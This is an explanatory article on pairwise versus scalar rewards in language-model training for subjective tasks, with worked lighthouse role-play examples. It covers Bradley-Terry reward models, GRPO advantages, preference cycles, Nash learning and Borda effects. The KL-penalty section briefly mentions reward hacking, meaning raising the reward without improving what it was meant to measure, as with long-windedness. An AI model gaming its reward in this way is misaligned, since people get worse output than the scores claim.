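# Pairwise preference rewards and scalar rewards for training language models on subjective tasks

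## What are scalar and pairwise rewards, and where does each enter training?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its attempts numerical scores and making high-scoring results more likely in future. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and has seen demonstrations of good answers. In mathematics and programming, the score is fairly easy to get because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. No such test exists for a love poem or a consoling reply to someone who has lost a job, so developers need a person or a machine to judge the quality. The judge can read one response and give it a mark, or read two and pick the better one.

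A scalar reward is a mark given to one response as a single number. A pairwise preference reward is a training signal that comes from judgements of which of two responses is better. Some methods have a judge order four or more responses at once, and the term comparative reward covers both pairs and larger groups. Since 2023, several papers have argued that comparative rewards produce better models on subjective tasks. This claim is hard to settle, partly because comparison can enter training at several points and the papers do not all refer to the same one.

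### A role-play prompt and four replies

Take a role-play request. The prompt holds a character profile (Marta, who keeps a remote lighthouse in the 1890s and is dry and unsentimental) and the conversation so far, which ends with the user asking whether the nights get lonely. Suppose one model, on four tries, writes these replies:

- A: "Lonely? The lamp wants trimming every four hours. You need free time to be lonely."
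- B: "I count the ships. On foggy nights I count them twice."
- C: "Sometimes, yes. But the work keeps me busy, and the sea is beautiful."
- D: "Living in a lighthouse has both advantages and disadvantages when it comes to solitude."

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. In *CPO* (2025), a study of role-play training from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, Ye, Wang and colleagues define the task as drawing a response o from the policy π(· | q, P), given a dialogue history q and a character profile P. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different responses. Many training methods draw several responses to the same prompt, called a response group. A group of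 four keeps the arithmetic in an example simple, but Ye and colleagues draw 16 responses per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm GRPO, used 64.

Training then raises the probability of some of these replies and lowers that of others, depending on their rewards. The rewards usually come from a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model is trained to predict human judgements of responses. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare responses. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert observes that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy, but they cost less to set up and developers use them widely.

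Marta's reply comes from a subjective task, one whose results people judge by preference because nobody can check an answer as correct. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. A task can be hard to check without being subjective. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) covers graduate-level questions whose answers, such as equations and matrices, can be written in many equivalent forms. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed. In the 168 cases where the annotators agreed with each other, o3 was right 94% of the time. A language model can therefore judge a task that isn't subjective, since whether two answers are equivalent is a matter of fact. Role-play, by contrast, is mostly subjective. An 1890s keeper who mentions a mobile phone has made a checkable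 mistake, but no fact makes reply A better than reply B.

### From people's comparisons to a score

The standard procedure for subjective tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations. They then collect human comparisons of its responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and use the reward model's scores to train the policy.

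The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, though these pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged the loss over them. Researchers ask people to compare responses partly because labelers often find it hard to assign a score directly, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues note in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023).

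To turn the comparisons into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that item A beats item B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r, which may be any real number, gives the form in use today. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

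Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number after the last token of the response. To fit it, developers minimise, over all pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

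Suppose a labeler preferred reply A to reply D. If the reward model currently scores them equally, the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if A scores two points higher than D, and rises to 2.13 if D scores two points higher than A. The loss is steepest on pairs the model gets badly wrong, so those pairs change its parameters most.

Once trained, the reward model no longer needs pairs. It takes a prompt and one response and returns one number, which is called pointwise scoring. The scores reflect the comparisons used in training, but they lose anything that a difference between two scores cannot express. For example, they cannot represent intransitive preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

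Adding ten points to the score of every reply to Marta's prompt does not change the loss, because the loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the loss does not make them comparable across prompts. ByteDance's *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a calibration problem, because the learning algorithm may respond incorrectly to the size of a reward from one context to the next.

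In the last phase the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the one from the first phase, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give two practical reasons for the term. It preserves variety in the responses, and it limits reward hacking, which is raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A familiar example is long-windedness, which is why Ye and colleagues penalize overlong role-play replies.

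### From a score to an update

Most early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this phase. PPO subtracts the expected reward from the actual reward to get an advantage, which determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of a response. An additional network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. It is typically about as large as the policy and needs a similar amount of memory and computation.

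Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* replaces its estimate with the average reward of the response group, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For the i-th response in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G,

Âᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Every token of a response receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, and a cap limits the size of each step.

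Let an LLM judge mark the four lighthouse replies out of five, one at a time, and give 4, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 3.75. Replies A, B and C lie 0.25 above it and D lies 0.75 below. The standard deviation is the square root of (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 4, or 0.433. The advantages are therefore +0.58 for each of A, B and C, and −1.73 for D. (Software that divides by three instead of four inside the square root gives +0.50 and −1.50.)

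The update will rightly push the model away from D. It will also push it equally towards A, B and C, although most readers would probably find C the flattest and the least like Marta. The judge may well have been able to tell C from A, but the marks did not record the difference, so the policy cannot learn it from this group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference between replies count as much as a large one. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 give exactly the same advantages as 4, 4, 4 and 3, or 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9. Ye and colleagues object to this in role-play, where replies tend to get similar scores and the judge is inconsistent. A reply that gets 0.8 on one reading may get 0.7 or 0.9 on the next. In the lighthouse group, if a second reading moved the single 3 from D to C, the advantage of C would fall from +0.58 to −1.73. If the judge gave all four replies a 4, the group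 would provide no training signal, because every deviation from the mean would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *MGE-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical training, writes the formula that way and notes that every reply in a uniform group gets an advantage of zero.

Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, fixes one problem with fitted reward models: adding ten points to every reply to a prompt no longer has any effect. Wu and colleagues had pointed out that PPO lacks this property, so two reward models with identical information about preferences can lead it to different policies. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group-relative advantage as a good match for reward models because they are trained on comparisons. However, GRPO compares scores rather than the replies themselves, and the judge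 that produced the scores may have scored each reply separately.

### Three stages at which a judgement can be comparative

Much of the argument about scalar and pairwise rewards becomes clearer when writers specify which stage of training they mean: collecting judgements, producing the reward model's or judge's output, or updating the policy.

When developers collect feedback, people can rank responses or rate them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as side information. Some labelers compare two responses on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which had eight points in Anthropic's early work, but training on these data has commonly reduced the answer to a plain choice of one response. Ratings can also be turned into pairs. The UltraFeedback dataset started from ratings of single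 responses and paired the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. Developers can also train a reward model on ratings without making pairs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes doing this by regression, minimising the squared error between the predicted reward and the rating a person gave.

The output stage concerns what the reward model or judge is shown and what it returns. In the notation of *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a pointwise model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, while a pairwise model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the better one. The same language model can do either, depending on its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes both kinds of prompt, one for comparing two assistants and one for giving a rating from 1 to 10.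 *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, has a pointwise judge that also gives an integer from 1 to 10 (with a default of 5 if no score can be found after three attempts). It also has a judge that ranks four shuffled responses shown together, and the ranks are converted to 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The method of Ye and colleagues falls in between, since their judge reads the whole group and gives each reply a numerical score that takes the others into account.

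A method can compare replies at the output stage and still train the policy on ordinary scalars at the update stage. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use a judge to compare role-play replies in pairs. They give the winner a positive reward and the loser a negative one, add a bonus for variety, and normalise the totals as GRPO does. They describe the method as needing no scalar rewards, which is true of the judge's output, but the update still receives one number per reply. Wu and colleagues do the reverse. Their reward model scores each response alone, and their update uses the difference between two scores.

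Direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its cross-entropy loss replaces the reward with β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Because this is still the Bradley-Terry loss, Raheja and Pochhi classify DPO as a method that approximates pairwise preferences with a score for each response.

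| Method | Collection | Output | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | People compare or rank | One score per response | One number per response |
| Regression on ratings | People rate single responses | One score per response | One number per response |
| Prompted judge, marks out of five | No human judgements needed | One mark per response | One number per response |
| Wu and colleagues | People compare | One score per response | Difference between two scores |
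| Xu and colleagues | People compare | Probability of beating a reference answer | That probability |
| Ye and colleagues | No human judgements needed | Scores given with the whole group in view | One number per response |
| Cao and colleagues | No human judgements needed | Winner of each pair | One number per response |
| DPO | People compare | None | The pair itself |

Standard RLHF thus collects preferences as comparisons but uses scalars from the reward model's output onward. A prompted judge that scores responses out of five uses scalars throughout. Both are called scalar reward, but evidence that one works badly does not automatically count against the other.

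### The claim about lost information

Cao and colleagues argue that most methods collect judgements in pairs and then reduce them to a score for each response, which discards the relative structure of the evaluation. They say that because people compare responses while the policy learns from each in isolation, the learning signal can become unstable and the resulting model worse aligned. Raheja and Pochhi also count the conversion to single scores as one of two approximations in standard RLHF. The other is relying on the reward model to generalise to responses unlike those it was trained on.

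Other versions of the complaint are about judges that read one response at a time. *UniCreative* (2026), on creative writing, argues that a score such as 8/10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that pointwise scores have a "discriminability ceiling", a limit to how finely they can tell responses apart. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about role-play, where two replies may differ only in tone and a vague criterion gives both the same score. These objections apply less to a reward model trained on comparisons, because it outputs decimals and rarely produces ties.

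The lighthouse replies show how much depends on this. Suppose that a fitted reward model gives them 1.31, 1.12, 0.95 and −0.40, and that a judge who sees all four at once ranks them in the same order, A to D. The GRPO formula then gives three different sets of advantages:

| Reply | Marks out of five | Advantage | Fitted score | Advantage | Rank points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +0.58 | 1.31 | +0.84 | 4 | +1.34 |
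| B | 4 | +0.58 | 1.12 | +0.56 | 3 | +0.45 |
| C | 4 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.30 | 2 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 | −1.73 | −0.40 | −1.70 | 1 | −1.34 |

The fitted scores are scalar and still separate A from C, so the tie came from the coarse marks, not from using one number per reply. The ranking separates A and C more sharply and changes the push on C from upward to downward. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse C is than B, which the ranking does not record. It puts equal steps between neighbours, although D is far behind and the other three are close. A ranking also does not show whether the replies are any good, since four dreadful replies would receive the same 4, 3, 2 and 1. Lambert makes the related point that in human data the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown.

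The claim has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that comparison at the output or update stage preserves information about quality that scores discard. The second is that a policy trained with that information becomes better aligned on subjective tasks, meaning that people prefer what it writes. A judge could correctly prefer A to C and the trained model could still be no better, for example because the judge also tends to favour whichever reply comes first.

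## When can one score per response represent people's comparisons?

One score per response can fully represent people's comparisons when their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, because a developer can then calculate every comparison from the scores. Many sets of choices don't follow the model, and a simple test can show whether a given set does.

The test uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of people who choose the first response of a pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the first response's score minus the second's, so they must add up to zero around any loop, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities. That set is unique except that the same constant can be added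 to every score.

Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each of these preferences has log-odds of about 1. If differences between scores are log-odds, people should choose A over C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The best-fitting scores predict 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C. These scores rank the three responses correctly but misstate the strength of the preferences.

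One score per response can fail to represent people's comparisons even when those comparisons contain no cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) distinguishes cycles from a cyclic component, which is the part of preferences that scores cannot express. Transitive preferences can still have a cyclic component. Evidence of this component is easier to find than evidence of actual cycles.

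### Three groups of readers

Scores do worse when the majority preferences form a cycle. Take replies A, B and C from the lighthouse example, and suppose that three equally large groups of readers rank them as follows:

- Readers who want Marta's bluntness prefer A to B to C.
- Readers who want atmosphere prefer B to C to A.
- Readers who want a straight answer to the question prefer C to A to B.

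Two thirds of readers prefer A to B (the bluntness and straight-answer readers), two thirds prefer B to C (the bluntness and atmosphere readers), and two thirds prefer C to A (the atmosphere and straight-answer readers). These majorities form a cycle, even though every reader has a consistent order of preference.

The log-odds are 0.69 for each link and add up to 2.08, so no scores can reproduce them. Because the three replies have exactly symmetrical positions in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts a probability of one half for every comparison. Collecting more comparisons would not change this.

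Equal scores are not obviously a bad training signal here, since none of the three replies has a better claim than the others. But a developer looking at the scores would conclude that readers are indifferent, when in fact they split two to one on every pair. (A reward equal to each reply's win rate has the same problem, since each reply wins half its comparisons.)

### A preference model that can hold the cycle

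A model that reads both responses together can output any probability for any pair, so it can represent a cycle. But its output may change when the responses swap places, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses, reaching 120 pairs for a group of 16.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both with what they call a general preference model. It reads each response once and outputs a list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest version the vector for response i has two coordinates, (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the preference score for i over j is

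s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ, with P(i preferred to j) = σ( s(i, j) ).

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probability that i is preferred to j and the probability that j is preferred to i add up to one. Bradley-Terry is the special case where every vector has the form (r, 1), which reduces the formula to rᵢ − rⱼ.

For vectors of length one, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from i to j. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.866, and σ(0.866) is about 0.70, so the model predicts a majority of about 70% for each comparison in the cycle. The full model also learns a scale for each prompt, and a scale of 0.80 would lower the prediction to two thirds.

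With longer vectors, the model adds up several such products, one for each pair of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses. They also tested it on artificial cycles they built from the UltraFeedback dataset's separate ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four sets of cycles, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. That result mainly confirms the mathematics, because the test was designed to contain cycles. Any scalar model must get at least one link of a three-way cycle wrong, so it could score at most 67%.

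Two coordinates are not enough for all four lighthouse replies if every reader puts D last. In the plane, a reply beats those that lie within the half-circle ahead of it. For A, B and C all to beat D, they would have to fit inside one half-circle, but they are spread round the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a general version for a response that beats every member of a cycle. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number of them some cycle leaves no room for such a response. Their remedy is to add the two kinds of model together:

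s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + (cyclic term).

The scalar part can then rank D below the rest, while the cyclic term represents the preferences among A, B and C. This seems a sensible design for role-play, where some replies are plainly bad and people disagree about the good ones.

Tests on ordinary preference data do not show whether cycles matter in practice. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, with the right choice fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the chat questions from 88.6% with Bradley-Terry to 93.6%, while its reasoning accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.4%. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, found the opposite with a model that reads both responses together. Reasoning accuracy rose from 87.8% to 94.8%, and chat accuracy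 fell from 99.4% to 98.9%. Cycles are unlikely to explain a gain in reasoning, where one answer is usually wrong, so seeing the two answers together probably helps for other reasons.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model that holds a cycle leaves open what the policy should do about it, since no reply is best. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it. Writing P(π ≻ π′) for the average chance that policy π beats policy π′, they look for

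π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

which is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching to something else, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In the lighthouse example, a policy that always writes A loses two to one against a policy that always writes C. Always writing B or always writing C also loses two to one against one of the other replies. The Nash solution is to write each reply a third of the time, which wins half the comparisons against any policy that chooses among these replies.

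When the three groups are the same size, the replies get equal scores, which also give a policy no reason to move away from an even mixture. The methods differ when the groups are slightly unequal. If bluntness readers make up 34% of the population and the other two groups 33% each, reply A has the highest fitted score by a tiny margin, and a policy that only maximises the score will write A every time. The Nash solution stays close to even, at 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos and colleagues give a similar example and argue that the Nash policy better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

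The penalty for drifting from the reference model reduces this contrast. The fitted gap between A and C is about 0.027. Score-based training that starts from an even mixture would make A about 1.3 times as likely as C with β = 0.1, and about 14 times as likely with β = 0.01. How much the scores distort the outcome therefore depends a good deal on how hard the developer optimises them.

Nash learning also preserves less diversity than the example suggests. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses and two groups of people who disagree about them. If one group is even slightly larger, with 51% of people for example, unregularised Nash learning puts all the probability on that group's favourite, as score-based training does. The Nash policy mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, and a disagreement between two groups doesn't create one.

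Munos and colleagues also argue that, even when Bradley-Terry holds perfectly, the policy with the highest average score may not be the one people prefer if the choice of policies is constrained. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong response have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9. Without constraints, always writing the strong response is best by any measure. But suppose the policy must write the weak response exactly twice as often as the strong one. It can do this by mixing them, two thirds weak and one third strong, or by never writing either and always writing the middling response. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but people prefer the middling response to the mixture 50 times out of 99.

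The mixture gets its high average from a few very good responses, but once a response is almost certain to win, a higher score adds little to its chance of winning. Although the constraint looks artificial, a strong penalty for leaving the reference model can have a similar effect. The example shows that average score and chance of winning are different goals, and it isn't obvious that a near-even split should settle which is better. It does not show that scores lose information, because a developer could compute every win probability from the three scores and maximise the chance of winning instead. Ye, Xiong and colleagues note that if the game's payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, the game separates under Bradley-Terry into two ordinary reward-maximisation problems.

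Munos and colleagues say that their text summarisation experiments illustrate how to implement the method and do not aim to show that it is superior.

### Fitted scores follow average win rates

Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores even when people's choices don't follow the model. The scores still have an exact meaning in an idealised case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the best-fitting scores rank responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, this is the Borda rule, which ranks candidates by the total number of rivals that voters place below them.

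The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. For a response y, that condition says

average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y preferred to z),

where z is a response drawn from the same pool. The fitted model may get every single comparison wrong, but it gets each response's overall win rate right. The left side rises with r(y), so a higher win rate always means a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows the Borda count.

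A Borda-like rule tends to favour responses that few people dislike. Suppose 60% of readers rank A over C over D, and the other 40%, who find A rude, rank C over D over A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. C loses to A but beats D every time, so its average win rate is 70% and the fitted score puts it first. Nash learning would put all its probability on A because it is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

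Both results are defensible, since Borda avoids a reply that 40% of readers put last and Nash learning follows the majority in every head-to-head vote. But the Borda result is a concern for role-play, because C is the flattest of the three good replies. Halpern and colleagues report the general complaint that Borda can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

The win rate also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. If the policy writes three close paraphrases of C, readers will split evenly between C and each paraphrase, and C's win rate falls from 70% to 58%. A still has 60% and now comes first, although no reader's preferences have changed. Near-duplicates are common because a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, and prove that adding a near-copy then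 hardly changes the scores. But the developer must first decide how to measure similarity, and the guarantee depends on the quality of that measure. Adding a near-copy can also change the solution of Nash learning in ways that matter, although adding an exact copy cannot.

Scores can go wrong in this way even if everyone agrees about quality. Xing considers people who share one true ranking, A over B over C, but notice some differences more easily than others. For example, C's flaws might be obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. People might then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Most people choose correctly in every pair, but B has a win rate of 64% and gets the highest score, because the fitted model treats differences that people overlook as if they didn't exist.

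Real reward models add another source of error because they compute all their scores from shared parameters and cannot adjust each one freely. Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can, for some populations, score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

### Comparisons do not show who disagrees

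Developers could preserve cycles by using the comparisons directly instead of scores, but the comparisons already leave out some information about the people who made them.

If half of readers rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, every pairwise comparison comes out at 50%. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and A is nobody's favourite in the second, but no analysis of the pairwise percentages could tell the two populations apart. A third population, in which everyone is indifferent and picks at random, would also produce the same percentages. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the point that when people must choose one of two options, their anonymous answers cannot separate lasting differences between people from the lack of a strict preference.

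Kim and colleagues want policies to represent each group in proportion to its size, but different populations can produce identical comparisons. Their method therefore recovers a range of possible group sizes and chooses a policy that suits that range.

Comparisons also hide how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose three quarters of readers prefer A to C by one point on their own scale, and the remaining quarter prefer C by four points. If each reader chooses according to Bradley-Terry, A wins 55% of the time, even though C's average reward is 0.25 points higher. A would also win 55% of the time if every reader preferred it by 0.21 points. The same win rate can therefore come from a population that would be more satisfied on average with C or from one that would be more satisfied with A.

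Halpern and colleagues survey work on how much average satisfaction a policy can lose for this reason, and that work gives Nash learning its strongest theoretical support. In the analysis, each person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The loss is the ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward the policy achieves. For score-based training without a penalty for drift, the worst-case ratio is at least about η when η is large, and it may grow as fast as η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they do not predict the loss for an ordinary set of annotators.

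A small change in data collection would help more with identifying groups than a change of algorithm. Suppose each reader in the two populations above that split evenly on every pair compares A with B and also B with C, and the developer keeps each reader's two answers together. No reader chooses B both times in the population where B is nobody's favourite, while half the readers do in the other population. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the full mix of annotator types under mild conditions. Raheja and Pochhi state a stricter requirement, that annotators must rank three or more responses. Under either requirement, the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person, and standard training on pairs discards that information.

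### How common are cycles?

Theoretical estimates of how often cycles occur depend on the number of responses and the assumptions made about people's preferences. If three people each rank three responses at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle is only 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under two standard models of random preferences, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. But people's preferences are not random in this way. If nearly everyone ranks a response last, no cycle will include it. A cycle among thousands of possible responses may also have little effect on a policy that writes only a few of them.

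The best human data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Xing finds a cyclic component in its votes that is larger than sampling noise would explain. This is good evidence that scores do not fit the votes exactly, but it does not establish that majorities form cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beats every other model in a selection from the same site, even though the votes violate stricter assumptions such as a total ordering. Arena votes compare chatbots across many prompts, but training needs comparisons among several replies to one prompt, and those preferences could be more or less cyclic.

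Poor predictions by reward models are weaker evidence that one score per response can't represent people's comparisons. Ye, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models shows how hard it is to approximate human preferences with such models. But disagreement between people could produce that figure by itself. In the three-group lighthouse example, a model with the exact probability for every comparison would still predict only 67% of individual votes correctly.

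Researchers have measured cycles more directly in LLM judges. A cycle may be only noise, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one in a quarter of all triples. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which used general assistant answers and varied their order to reduce position bias, reports an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds intransitive judgements from GPT-4-Turbo in all four of its test scenarios, and generally more when the models being compared were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was consistently less transitive, which the paper attributes to it failing to tell the answers apart and falling back on biases.

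If that explanation is right, many of these cycles are mistakes, and a scalar model that removes them might give the policy a better signal than a preference model that reproduces them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a more favourable explanation, in which a language model switches between several coherent orders of preference and the cycle appears only when researchers pool its answers. That would resemble the case of the three groups of readers, except that all three orderings would come from one judge.

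No one appears to have measured how often cycles occur in role-play comparisons, either for human readers or for LLM judges. We might expect some because the replies in a response group come from a single policy and are often close in quality, and because readers may care about different things, such as voice, atmosphere or warmth, but these are guesses. To check them, researchers could show the same readers all three pairs from many sets of three replies, and repeat some comparisons to find out how many cycles are noise.

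## Do people judge more precisely by comparing or by scoring?

People usually compare two things faster and more consistently than they score each one alone. But a comparison carries less information than a score, so it isn't obvious which format gives better estimates from the same number of judgements. A plain preference also doesn't record how much better the winner is, which matters when a policy has to trade one improvement against another.

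### Seven tasks for crowdworkers

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test whether people compare two items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting. If they do, scores should be at least as useful as comparisons, because subtracting two scores shows which item is better, but the two scores can't be recovered from one comparison.

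Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, and randomly gave each worker either a scoring version or a comparison version. In one task, workers either estimated the ages of people in photographs or picked the older of two people. The team then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. The table gives the revised figures from their 2015 paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

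| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
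| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on six of the seven tasks. The search results and taglines had no correct answers, so "error" for those tasks means how often workers disagreed. These two tasks most resemble role-play, and comparing reduced disagreement only a little on one and slightly increased it on the other. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste, which no format would remove.

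Comparing was faster than scoring on every task. However, the times are for a whole task, and the comparison version presented the questions in pairs, so the workers comparing may have had fewer answers to give.

### How much noise can a comparison afford?

A choice between two items provides at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can provide several. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how much less noise comparisons must have than scores to make up for this.

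In their model, each item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person takes the difference between two qualities, adds noise with standard deviation σ, and picks the first item if the result is positive. (This is the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses bell-shaped noise.) Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items or over all the pairs of those items, and every quality lies within a distance B of zero. With the best method of estimation, the worst-case expected squared error per item is

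scoring: σ_c² · d/n

comparing: between b_low · σ² · d/n and b_high · σ² · d/n,

where b_low and b_high depend only on σ and B. Both errors contain the same factor d/n, so the number of items and the number of judgements have no bearing on which format is better. Comparing is better if b_high · σ² is less than σ_c², and scoring is better if b_low · σ² is greater than σ_c².

The theorem leaves a wide gap between these conditions. With the constants from the 2014 paper, σ = 10 and B = 1, comparing is certain to be better only if σ_c is above about 92, and scoring only if σ_c is below about 0.14. Most real tasks probably fall in between.

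A standard large-sample calculation gives a more usable threshold when the differences in quality between items are small relative to the noise. The error from comparing is then about (π/4) · σ² · d/n, so comparing is more precise than scoring if the comparison noise σ is less than about 1.13 times the scoring noise σ_c.

With 450 judgements, raters can score each of ten similar replies 45 times or compare each of the 45 pairs ten times. If the noise in a score is one point, scoring has a squared error of 1/45, or 0.022. If the noise in a comparison is 0.8 points, comparing has a squared error of 0.011 and is better than scoring. If it is 1.5 points, the squared error is 0.039 and scoring is better. With 4,500 judgements, all of these errors would be ten times smaller, but the better method in each case would be the same.

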